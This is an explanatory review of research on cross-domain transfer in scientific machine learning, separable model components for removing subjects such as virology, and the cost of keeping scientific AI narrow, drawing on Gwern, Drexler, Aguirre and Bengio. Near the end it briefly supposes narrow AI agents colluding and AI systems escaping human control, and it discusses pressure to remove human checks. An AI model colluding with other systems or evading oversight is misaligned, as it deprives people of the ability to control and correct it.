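Jablonka and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, on small sets of chemistry questions and answers. According to the review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, the fine-tuned model matched or beat specialised models on various tasks. It needed fewer training examples to reach similar accuracy when predicting whether a mixture of metals forms a single solid phase. The team also tested it on alloys with no exact match in a Google search, which makes it less likely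 that the answers were in GPT-3's original training data.

In a follow-up with some of the same researchers, *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models*, Van Herck, Gil and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open language models on 22 messier datasets from working scientists. In one dataset, each polymer was a string of 20 units labelled A or B, and the task was to predict whether the polymer would stick strongly to a surface. The best language model was right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for boosted trees and 90% for a random forest. The labels were arbitrary, so the model could not have relied on facts about A or B from its earlier training.

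With only 80 training examples, a language model also classified liquids as high or low viscosity with 80% accuracy. Traditional methods did about as well, but they also did about as well as language models on a set of 275,000 melting points, so these two cases give no sign that scarce data favoured the language models. Van Herck and colleagues didn't compare the language models with the same networks started from random weights, so the results can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

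Joint training on related assays is a more direct example. Adrian and colleagues trained Chemprop, without pretraining, on six properties from a public dataset. The table gives the squared correlation between its predictions and the measurements.

| Property | Training molecules | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction unbound in rat plasma | 120 | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Fraction unbound in human plasma | 135 | 0.190 | 0.572 |
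| Solubility | about 2,000 | 0.296 | 0.380 |
| Transport by a cell-membrane protein | about 2,000 | 0.475 | 0.519 |
| Breakdown by rat liver enzymes | about 2,000 | 0.596 | 0.602 |
| Breakdown by human liver enzymes | about 3,000 | 0.566 | 0.558 |

The two smallest tasks gained by far the most. They also measure nearly the same thing in two species, so they may have helped each other more than the other four tasks helped them. The test sets were small, so the exact gains are uncertain. In a second public collection, joint training lowered the score on the smallest of five assays, which had about 1,000 training molecules, from 0.338 to 0.252.

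Among jointly trained models, the pretrained KERMT had its largest advantage over Chemprop on assays with more than 10,000 measurements, so pretraining did not help small datasets most either. Adrian and colleagues suggest that KERMT overfits small datasets because it has about 51 million parameters, compared with Chemprop's 5 million. A large pretrained model can help more with a small task, but it can also memorise the task's examples more easily. A version of KERMT twice as large did worse, especially with less data.

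KPGT, the other pretrained model, did best on small datasets. Its pretraining included standard chemical descriptors, properties that software can calculate from a molecule's structure. Adrian and colleagues think the descriptors may be most useful when there are few measurements to learn from.

### Does pretraining help more as the data shrink?

Two projects in 2026 tested whether pretraining helps more when data is scarce, and they got different results. Each compared pretrained and randomly initialised copies of one network by training both on progressively smaller samples of the same dataset.

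Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, pretrained a network to complete strings of nested brackets. They then fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 108,446 molecules to predict an electronic property. Its advantage over a randomly initialised copy grew steadily as the number of molecules fell. The bracket strings contained no chemistry, so the network must have learned something more general, perhaps a better way of relating distant parts of a string.

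The pattern did not extend to their smallest dataset, which has 642 molecules. In that experiment, all the networks also trained on 250,000 unlabelled molecules before fine-tuning. When an earlier stage of training on an artificial task was added, four of the five artificial tasks they tried made the average error worse. A public model pretrained on about 400 times as many molecules did 12% worse than their baseline. Friedemann and colleagues think the dataset is too small to measure such differences reliably.

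Sieben and Zimmermann (2026), in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, found no sign that pretraining helps more when data are scarce. They expected networks without pretraining to catch up with pretrained ones as the datasets grew, but any gap stayed about the same. Their networks had 41 million parameters and read molecules as strings, much like those in the bracket experiment, so size alone is unlikely to explain why the results disagree, but the two experiments used different pretraining data and target tasks.

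Boosted trees that used fingerprints and 217 calculated descriptors performed best overall across 64 datasets. Their lead was clearest when predicting a number, while differences on yes/no tasks were small enough to be noise. The descriptors also give a model knowledge from earlier chemistry, since chemists worked out how to calculate them long before anyone made the new measurements. That knowledge can therefore help with a small dataset even without a broadly trained network.

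Some of what the networks learned in pretraining had little to do with chemistry. Sieben and Zimmermann pretrained one version on English Wikipedia articles instead of molecules. On a set of tasks about how strongly molecules act on proteins, this version improved on a random network by 5.9, almost as much as the version pretrained on molecules (6.4). On a test for mutagenic molecules, pretraining on Wikipedia gave no benefit.

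Other recent results are also mixed:

- *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fine-tuned models on between 900 and 70,000 metal-containing molecules. Pretraining significantly improved accuracy, although these molecules looked very different from the ones in pretraining.
- *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) compared 28 pretrained models on 25 datasets. All but one were no better than an ordinary fingerprint.

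### Tuned specialists with a fifth of the data

*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* is the broadest challenge to pretrained scientific models. For DNA and satellite images, it starts with a standard convolutional network, uses an automated search to choose how many positions each layer reads at once and how far apart they are, and then tunes the training settings. For forecasting, it tunes a classical method that predicts the next value from a weighted sum of earlier ones.

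| Field | Tasks | Tuned specialist | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (average score) | 18 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Satellite images (average score) | 9 | 77.9 | 78.8 |
| Forecasting (average error, lower is better) | 28 | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The paper's introduction describes the forecasting method as matching or beating every open-source pretrained model, but in its results a model called TTM is slightly ahead. Their closeness is still remarkable, because the forecasting specialist has at most 513 parameters and TTM has millions. In genomics, much of the specialist's lead came from one group of tasks, predicting chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around.

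The researchers repeated the comparison with only 20% of each task's training data. In genomics, where the specialist had led with all the data, two pretrained models now beat it. This supports the usual argument that tasks with little data gain the most. The pretrained model that had done worst of the three in genomics with the full data now did best. In each of the other fields, one pretrained model beat the specialist, but this was not a shift, since pretrained models were already ahead there with the full data.

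A fifth of a large dataset can still be thousands of examples, so this is a mild test of scarcity. The paper calls for benchmarks with less data. It also includes a harsher test in forecasting, where the classical method learned from at most the last 512 values of the series it was predicting. At short range, the classical method was competitive with all the pretrained models except Toto, which was not publicly available.

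The genomics comparison predates AlphaGenome and NTv3, so it doesn't show whether a tuned specialist could match them on small datasets.

### Fine-tuning on a small dataset or mixing it in

Most of these experiments fine-tuned a model on the small task at the end, when every update uses that task's data. But a dataset of 3 million tokens mixed into a 200-billion-token training set makes up only 0.0015% of it. If the model reads everything once, almost every update comes from other data, and later updates may undo what it learned from the small dataset. Gato's success after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of a new stacking task therefore doesn't show that those demonstrations would have had much effect if mixed into its original training data.

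The loss of influence may be sudden. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what a model learns from one part of a mixture can shift abruptly as that part's share or the model's size changes.

Developers can repeat a small dataset to give it more influence. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models of about a billion parameters. They pretrained some on 200 billion tokens of general text alone and others on a mixture in which up to 5% came from a specialised dataset of 300 million tokens. They then fine-tuned all the models on the specialised data. Including the specialised data in pretraining lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music notation, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry.

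When the specialised data made up 5% of the pretraining mix, the model went through them about 33 times. Models fine-tuned on those data alone started to overfit after about five passes. Baek and colleagues argue that the surrounding general text keeps the model from memorising the repeated examples.

That protection was limited when the music experiment was repeated with only 30 million or 3 million tokens of specialised data. Early mixing helped at both sizes when pretraining was short, but longer pretraining reduced the benefit and could make early mixing harmful. Even a 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens means repeating the smallest dataset 67 times. Adding the data only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better for the 30-million-token dataset, but the model still overfitted the smaller one. A very small dataset can have too little influence if the model sees it only once, but repeating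 it enough to matter can cause overfitting.

All these models trained on general text, so the experiment shows when to add specialised data rather than whether general text helped.

### Genomics data in the search for new materials

Data from another science sometimes help only if the model also has some data on the target task. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) found this when they fine-tuned language models for two kinds of discovery.

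In the materials task, the model had to give a crystal's exact formula from a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of the crystal's structure that left out its composition. The correct answers were materials added to a public database after the model's training data ended. In the genomics task, the model had to propose a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a specified level of activity in three cell types.

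Uzunoglu and colleagues studied facts that appear exactly once in the training data. A standard statistical method uses the share of such one-off observations to estimate how much remains unseen. If 30 of 100 recorded birds are each the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has roughly a 30% chance of being a new species. Likewise, a model that reflects its training data well should give more unfamiliar answers when many facts appear only once, and some of those answers will be discoveries while others will be wrong. In both tasks, models made more discoveries as the share of one-off facts rose, with the number of training examples held constant.

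The researchers then trained models on 4,000 materials examples and 4,000 genomics examples, varying the share of one-off facts in the genomics half. The models generally discovered more materials as that share rose, though not at every step. At the highest share, the model did slightly better than one trained on the materials examples alone. Models trained only on genomics did far worse at finding materials, and the share of one-off facts made no difference to their results.

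The small lead over the materials-only model could come from extra training, because the mixed model saw twice as many examples. Extra training can't explain why discoveries rose with the share of one-off facts, since every mixed model had the same number of examples. A plausible explanation is that the genomics data made the model more likely to propose unfamiliar answers, while the materials data taught it which answers made chemical sense. The team did not vary the number of materials examples, so it is unclear whether genomics data would help more if the model had only a few hundred materials examples.

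## Can models share learning while their parts stay separable?

Models can share learning across domains and still have parts that developers can remove, but with a trade-off. Removing a part deletes what the model learned only there, so no domain can use it, but leaves in place whatever the shared part learned from any domain. In the best recent experiments, this arrangement reduced accuracy in the remaining domains only slightly, but most of the models were small.

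If it works at scale, a developer could train one model on chemistry and virology together, benefit from the overlap, and release a version without most of the virology knowledge.

### How to test whether a part is separable

The only direct way to find out whether a part is separable is to remove it. A good test has three steps:

1. Remove the part and measure how much worse the model gets at that part's domain.
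2. Measure how much worse it gets at everything else.
3. Retrain it on a little data from the lost domain and measure how quickly the ability returns.

The third step matters because a model may still have the knowledge but not use it. The natural baseline is a model of the same design that was never trained on the domain. Even that model will usually have some ability in the domain, because it learns something useful from related ones.

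The table lists four designs, from the least separated to the most.

| Design | What the domains share | What developers can remove | What removal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared body with task heads | All but the last layers | One head | Stops the predictions but leaves the features behind |
| Shared body with adapters | A frozen body | One adapter | Restores the original body exactly |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Attention layers and often a shared expert | One expert | Hard to predict from the routing |
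| Experts trained apart, then merged | A common starting model | One expert | Removes the influence of data that only this expert saw |

### Task heads and adapters

The multitask drug-assay networks use task heads, which are separate final layers on a shared body. Deleting one assay's head doesn't change the predictions for the others, but the body keeps everything it learned from that assay, so a new head may need little data. In the AlphaGenome ablations, for example, outputs could still be trained to predict signals from the shared layers even when those signals hadn't been used to train the layers.

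An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the body stays frozen. In the common LoRA design, a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W also gets two thin matrices, A and B:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they add only 131,072 weights, or 0.8%. Removing the second term restores the original layer, so it doesn't affect the other domains. But the adapter can use the body's features while nothing it learns can improve the body, so transfer goes only one way.

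Adapters may also be too small to absorb a whole subject. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that LoRA adapters lack the capacity to learn as much as pretraining does. In their test, though, LoRA adapters learned as well as their new method on subjects with about 40 million tokens each, as long as all the data had correct subject labels.

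### What a router's choices can't show

In a sparse mixture of experts, the router sends each piece of input to only one or a few experts. Even if it sends each domain to a different expert, that expert doesn't necessarily hold the domain's knowledge, as a small example shows.

Suppose a flow simulator has one shared path and two experts, A and B, and describes each patch of fluid with two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The router picks A if x₁ is larger and B if x₂ is larger, and the model adds the chosen expert's output to the shared path's. A patch of river, (3, 1), goes to A, and a patch of water in porous rock, (1, 4), goes to B. The right answer for the porous patch is 6, and two different networks both get it:

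| | Shared path | Expert B | Prediction | Prediction without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | x₁ + x₂ = 5 | x₁ = 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Network 2 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ + x₂ = 5 | 6 | 1 |

Both networks send every porous patch to B, so their routing records are identical. The difference between them shows only when B is removed. Network 1 barely needs B, because its shared path has learned most of the physics of porous flow.

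The same problem affects Shodh-MoE, a recent physics model described in *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026). The model trained for 20,000 steps on equal amounts of open-channel flow and flow through porous material. Every patch passes through a shared expert and one expert chosen by the router. On held-out data, the router sent all the open-channel patches to one expert and all the porous patches to the other. Mean squared error was low on both, at about 0.0000025 for open channels and 0.0000018 for porous material.

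This division of labour is striking, but it doesn't establish what the title claims. Sharma and Sharma report no model trained on only one kind of flow, so there is no specialist score for calculating a transfer gain. They also report no model without experts, so we can't tell whether the two kinds of flow would have interfered in an ordinary network of the same size. Nor did they test the model with an expert removed. The shared expert's outputs were larger on average (0.52) than those of the two routed experts (0.30 and 0.38), so it may hold much of the knowledge about both flows. UMA's experts also divide up partly by dataset, but that too is evidence of how inputs are routed, not of what happens when an expert is removed.

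How often a router uses an expert is an equally poor guide to its importance. In *Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter language model on maths. They ranked the 128 experts in each layer by the size of each expert's output and the weight the router gave it, then removed the lower half, which had received roughly 40% of the routing. The average score on six maths competitions fell only from 37.9% to 37.7%.

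They then replaced the weaker half of the experts with altered copies of the stronger half before fine-tuning. This model scored 43.0%, and removing half of its experts lowered its score by 5 points. The two models had the same design and fine-tuning data, so the loss from removing experts can depend heavily on how training began.

### Training experts apart and merging them later

A more reliable way to separate domains is to train a different model on each. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) first trained one language model on a starting collection of text, then made eight copies and trained each on one domain, such as court opinions. To predict the next token, it averaged the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies that had better predicted the text so far.

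The table shows the average perplexity across the eight domains, first with all the experts and then without the expert for the domain being tested. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Starting text | All experts | Without the relevant expert |
|---|---|---|
| All eight domains | 17.2 | 26.6 |
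| Wikipedia | 17.7 | 29.6 |
| General web pages | 17.9 | 29.7 |
| StackOverflow, a programming forum | 18.4 | 31.1 |
| JavaScript code | 19.2 | 32.8 |

A single model trained with the same compute scored 19.8, though it had about an eighth as many parameters. Initial training on all eight domains gave the best predictions, but it also left the most ability in a domain after that domain's expert was removed. Li and colleagues point out that removing an expert guarantees forgetting only if the initial training text contained nothing from its domain.

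The other experts share no weights with the removed one, so removing it leaves them unchanged. However, this approach requires storing eight full models and often running several at once. Li and colleagues also didn't test how quickly retraining would restore the lost ability.

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) merged such experts into one network. They made three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and trained one on maths, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They kept the feedforward layers, which process one token at a time, from the three copies and the original model as separate experts. They averaged the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and then fine-tuned the merged network on all the data. It scored an average of 47.9 across a range of tests, compared with 43.4 for the same experts combined by the earlier method and 44.5 for one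 ordinary network trained on the same data.

This final stage gives up the guarantee, because once every part has trained on data from every domain, removing the code expert no longer removes the influence of the code data. The main experiments don't include a removal test, and the routing suggests that the results would be hard to predict. The network hardly used the code expert without a penalty for uneven use, but with the penalty it used that expert more than any other for both code and maths.

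*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the guarantee that parts stay separable and still produces one network. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text. For each of seven other collections, they trained a new expert beside the frozen public one, so every new expert was trained to work with it. They also derived the router's settings for each expert from that expert's own data. They could then combine all the experts in one network, or leave any out, without further training.

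The public model averaged 42.4 across 31 tasks, and the merged model averaged 52.4. In a smaller experiment with four experts, the team compared *FlexOlmo* with an ordinary, jointly trained mixture of experts to measure how much performance is lost by keeping the experts separate.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| *FlexOlmo* | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
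| Joint training, same data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

With equal compute, separate training did slightly better. When both models were trained on all the data, joint training led by 3.7 points, but the extra compute could explain some or all of that lead.

The team also left out the news expert. The chart in The Decoder's *FlexOlmo enables organizations to collaboratively train LLMs without data sharing* covers news writing, general multiple-choice questions, code and maths, and only the news score drops noticeably. This is a good result on the second step of the test but a weak check of the first. The public model already scored 76.0 on news writing without the news collection, compared with 80.7 for the full merged model, so removing the news expert could remove little ability.

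Code would be a harder case. On coding tests, the public model scored 1.1, the code expert 21.0 and the maths expert 15.8. Leaving out the code expert would remove the influence of the code collection, but the maths expert might still supply much of the coding ability. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found the same overlap. Training on maths raised their model's score on one coding test from 12.8 to 25.0, while training on code lowered its score on school maths problems from 14.7 to 12.0. Maths collections often include some programs, which may explain part of the gain. Removing a dataset therefore doesn't necessarily remove the related ability, partly because of positive transfer.

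### Confining a subject to removable weights

A newer approach trains on all the data at once but controls which weights each example can change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked parts of the gradient so that chosen examples mainly updated a reserved set of weights. The researchers later deleted those weights.

In one experiment, they applied this to 20 words and word fragments linked to virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter language model. Deleting the reserved weights initially raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After the team briefly fine-tuned the model on general text and retrained it on two virology documents, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above on virology. The model had therefore lost some knowledge of virology, but the rise in loss immediately after deletion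 was a poor measure of how much.

Gradient routing also works better when some labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues compared it with a design that gives each domain its own expert and uses only one expert at a time. If some of the unwanted stories had no label, the ordinary expert trained on them, so deleting the other expert did not remove the ability. With gradient routing, the reserved weights also help predict unlabelled examples, which Cloud and colleagues suggest leaves less error for the shared weights to learn from.

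Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much knowledge of a domain still leaks outside the weights reserved for it. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, reserving some weights for Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model retained only as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as it would have learned from about 1 million tokens in ordinary training.

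They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward units in each layer. After deleting those parts, they retrained the model on biology until it matched an ordinary model that had learned the subject from the start.

| How the model lost biology | Retraining steps needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 50 |
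| No biology articles in training | 325 |
| No biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 |
| Biology confined to weights that were then deleted | 350 |

By this measure, deletion worked as well as never having trained on the subject. The new model did only slightly worse on general topics, where an ordinary model could match its accuracy with about 5% less compute.

In the same experiment, leaving out the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics, even though it trained for just as many steps. It got better at culture, geography and history, probably because it spent more of its training on them. Confining biology preserved more ability in neighbouring subjects than removing all four groups of articles, but less than removing only the biology articles.

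Roland and colleagues extended this approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every feedforward layer of a shared core:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the user is allowed access to that subject and 0 if not. For virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns from it only a fraction of the time (half in the main experiment). Raising that fraction makes the model better at virology but leaves more of the subject in the core after the module is removed.

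Each model's score is its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained without the unwanted topics. In one comparison, it scored 0.61 on a removed topic, stories about deadlines, while a model that had never trained on such stories scored 0.65. That model scored so high because it could learn most of what it needed to predict deadline stories from other stories. Removing this shared knowledge would also damage the topics the developer wants to keep.

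Roland and colleagues tested an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After they removed a module, the model resisted retraining on that subject about as well as a model that had never seen it, and much better than one that had learned it and then been trained to forget it. Results across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters are also encouraging, because removal put larger models further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects while they stayed close on the rest.

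The retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect someone with much more data or compute to recover part of a removed ability, even from a model that never trained on the subject. A user might also supply the missing facts in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect this to work against their method too. All these removal tests used text or computer code, so they can't show how much a joint model of molecules and materials would lose if its developers removed one of the two.

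## Would keeping scientific AI narrow be costly?

The loss in performance would depend on which kind of breadth a rule restricted. Limiting each model to one dataset would probably make many predictions noticeably worse, especially in fields with few measurements. Letting a model use all the data from its own science would recover much of that loss. A ban on general text would mainly hurt tasks that depend on written knowledge. The best-known safety proposals, however, focus on what a system can do rather than how many sciences it learned from.

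### An argument in three steps

The case that narrowness is costly goes like this:

1. Training on more domains makes a model better at each of them.
2. Scientists and developers want the best tools.
3. A rule that keeps models narrow therefore gives up performance, and people will press to relax it or find ways around it.

Step 1 is too strong. Joint training improved UMA's large version in most fields but made its small version without a mixture of experts worse, and mouse data improved predictions of human gene activity only slightly. A safer claim is that most tasks benefit from some added data, which may be closely related to the task.

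Step 2 holds only if "best" covers more than accuracy. In forecasting, a tiny classical method was almost as accurate as the best pretrained model, and many users would accept the slightly lower accuracy because the method is so cheap to run. But a drug company screening millions of molecules might pay a lot for an equally small improvement.

Step 3 doesn't follow if developers can match the broad model's performance in a permitted way. For example, DPA4 beat UMA-M-1.1 on molecules without training on any other field. In that comparison, a ban on mixing fields would not have left DPA4's users with a worse model.

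### Putting a number on the cost

For any task, the cost of a rule can be defined as

cost = best unrestricted performance − best performance the rule allows

with the sign reversed if the score is an error. The cost is never negative, because anyone free of the rule could still use a permitted model. It differs from the transfer gain. If broader training improves one design but a specialist of another design is still the best available, the transfer gain is positive but the cost is zero.

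This invented example compares three rules for how a scientific model may be trained. The one-dataset rule limits each model to a single dataset. The one-science rule allows any data from one science. The any-science rule allows data from every science, but no general text and no training to take actions. The table gives the accuracy of the best model with each kind of training.

| Training data | Toxicity | Crystal stability | Side effects in a drug trial |
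|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Several datasets from one science | 86% | 90% | 63% |
| Several sciences | 87% | 89% | 66% |
| Several sciences, general text and actions | 85% | 88% | 74% |

The best unrestricted scores are 87%, 91% and 74%. A looser rule still permits the narrower models, so the costs in percentage points are:

| Rule | Toxicity | Crystal stability | Side effects in a drug trial |
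|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| One science | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Any science | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The broadest model is the best at only one task, predicting side effects, where it can use what it learned from text about diseases and drugs. Even there, the accuracy people lose by using a narrower model depends on what they may combine it with. If a doctor who has read the trial's written plan can raise the any-science model's accuracy from 66% to 71%, that model trails the broadest one by 3 points instead of 8.

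The performance lost under a rule that kept scientific AI narrow is harder to estimate, because the best model the rule would allow may not exist yet. Developers who can use any data have little reason to perfect a narrow model, so today's gaps between narrow and broad models may overstate the loss under such a rule. The gaps could also grow if broad models improve faster.

### Would related data be enough?

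How much a one-science rule would sacrifice depends on how much of the benefit of multi-domain training comes from closely related data. Machine-learning researchers argued about this online after DeepMind released Gato in 2022. Critics compared pretraining on one closely related task, on a collection of similar tasks, and on everything. They thought the best use of a fixed budget lay somewhere between the extremes, because Gato's ablations showed little benefit from distant domains. A developer who wanted a new robot skill could use all the computing to fine-tune the existing specialist agent for the most similar task.

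Defenders of Gato replied that a suitable specialist isn't always available, because the training examples might come from people, from agents that nobody kept, or from search programs too slow for practical use. They also thought Gato was too small to settle the matter, since early language models had often performed worse than specialists too, and had improved with size.

Later results give each side some support. In robotics, the clearest gains have come from training on data from other robots doing similar work, as the critics would expect. UMA supports the defenders' point about size, but its five datasets all record the same kind of physics calculation, so they are much more alike than an Atari game and a photograph. It is still unclear whether the best training mixture keeps getting broader as models grow.

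### A gap of 26 points on a science test

On *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE), general-purpose models beat science-specialised ones by 12 points on average, which seems to show that keeping scientific AI narrow would make it perform much worse. The gap is even wider under the definition above, which compares the best model in each group. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 54.9%, while the best specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%.

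The SEE team warns that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in model size, training and settings. All four specialised models are also fairly broad, since they can read written questions and images. One of them, Intern-S1-Pro, trained on general text, so all three rules in the example would forbid it. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of broad model, and it gives little evidence of how much a narrowness rule would reduce performance.

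SEE is more useful as a reminder that research questions often cross disciplines. Of its 1,116 questions, 514 span more than one of chemistry, biology and materials science. The models averaged 32.0% on these and 38.6% on the rest. A model that knew only chemistry would presumably struggle with many of the cross-disciplinary questions, though they may also be harder for other reasons.

### Costs that accuracy leaves out

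A rule requiring narrow models could leave laboratories with many more models to maintain. Merck's 30 drug properties might need 30 models, each with its own tests and updates. But updating one separate model doesn't affect the others, whereas MedGemma got worse at some tasks after an update. Separate training also wouldn't necessarily use much more computing, since combining languages in one model saved very little according to the formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted.

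Small fields would lose the most under a one-dataset rule. When Chemprop was trained on six drug properties together, predictions improved by far the most for the two properties with the fewest measurements. All the helpful data came from drug chemistry, so a one-science rule would have preserved that gain. But a one-science rule would still deprive small fields of general-purpose models, which researchers with no budget for building a model can use straight away.

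Someone also has to combine the results of separate tools. SEE tested eleven models with web search, ten of which could also run code. All eleven scored higher with tools than without, though the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Qwen3.8 Flash improved from 36.6% to 45.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon from 54.9% to 56.1%. SEE attributed 708 corrected answers to the tools, but also 250 new mistakes. Nearly half of the mistakes it could classify came from combining the evidence badly. The general-purpose models chose the tools and interpreted their results, which a strict narrowness rule would leave to scientists or simpler software.

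Broad models can be inconvenient for scientists as well. Anthropic's Claude models gave no answer to some SEE questions about viruses because of refusals or safety filters. A narrow model with no dangerous uses wouldn't need such filters.

### Would users abandon restricted tools?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that restricted AI is an unstable arrangement. A tool AI gives answers that people act on, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern expects agents to win partly because people are slow. If a chemist takes five days to check an AI system's analysis of an experiment, the work will take at least five days however fast the AI becomes, unless someone removes or shortens the check.

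Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose what to learn from. They can ask for the most informative examples, spend longer on hard problems and run experiments. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no actions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

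Gwern's essay gives a reason to expect pressure against a ban on actions, but not against a rule that limits a model to one science and lets it act. The essay is about agency, not breadth of training, and a narrow system can be an agent, as AlphaGo is in Go. A laboratory robot could choose its own experiments on one kind of catalyst and gain the advantages that Gwern describes without any data from other sciences. The same reasoning might be extended to breadth, since a broad model could in principle ignore irrelevant domains, but small networks often fail to do so, which is why they suffer negative transfer.

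Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning, because a system that only estimates probabilities can also help design experiments. If it predicts that one test would settle whether a compound is toxic and another would not, simple software can pick the first test. Gwern would probably call that choice a form of agency, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as agency. The rest is the empirical question of whether such a system can do as well as one that learns from the results of its own actions.

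*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large collection of task-focused systems, including some that develop new systems, could provide everything that a general agent could. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. People value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability, so there may be less pressure to build all-purpose agents. Language models have since weakened this argument by showing how easily one system can provide many services, but developers still adapt these models to particular jobs.

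Drexler's plan limits each system's task but leaves its knowledge broad. His main example is a translator, which needs to know about sport, history and chemistry to do its job well but only turns one piece of text into another. He expects a system for translating chemistry textbooks to benefit from models trained on mathematics texts. He thinks the best way to divide up training would be "soft" and chosen for efficiency, not to restrict what any part can do. His work therefore supports building separate, task-focused tools, but it gives little support for keeping each science's data separate.

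### Making AI safer without narrowing its data

Some supporters of restrictions accept that they would lose some performance, but think the restrictions are still worthwhile. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, proposes that society build "Tool AI" instead of systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Aguirre thinks we may "lose surprisingly little". He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", and that narrow systems can fail in unusual cases. But he argues that society can build more general systems later if it learns to make them safe, whereas it may not be able to undo a catastrophe.

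Aguirre supports his estimate by pointing out that some narrow systems are already superhuman, for example at games or scientific prediction. These examples show that narrow systems can be excellent, but broader training might still improve them. He also notes that many designs lie between narrow and fully general, and suggests combining several limited components under human oversight. The combined system could be highly capable and general, even though no single component would be.

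Human oversight may itself come to reduce performance. Gwern describes this happening in advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs. The human partners added a great deal at first, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games. Scientists may stay useful for longer because scientific work is less tidy than chess, but their oversight could eventually make results worse too.

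In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system with broad knowledge but no goals, whose only actions are estimates of how likely statements are to be true. They describe agency as a combination of the actions available to a system, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers that come with losing human control, so removing any one would prevent most of these dangers. Narrow training limits intelligence. They think narrow agents might be safe enough to use, but warn that several could still collude.

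*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a system could learn from general text without imitating the people who wrote it. Software would first mark most written statements as claims that someone made. If someone writes that a drug is safe, the system learns that a person said so, and has to work out separately whether it is true. It would likewise treat people's expressed goals as facts to explain. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. If users need the system to act, the predictor would first estimate the risk of harm, and separate code that people can inspect would carry out the action.

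The 2026 paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about training and how rare such predictors are. The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the dangers of an agent built around the predictor. The paper also sets out requirements for marking the text but doesn't provide a finished method. Nobody can say how much performance this route to safety would sacrifice until someone builds a full system and compares it with ordinary models.

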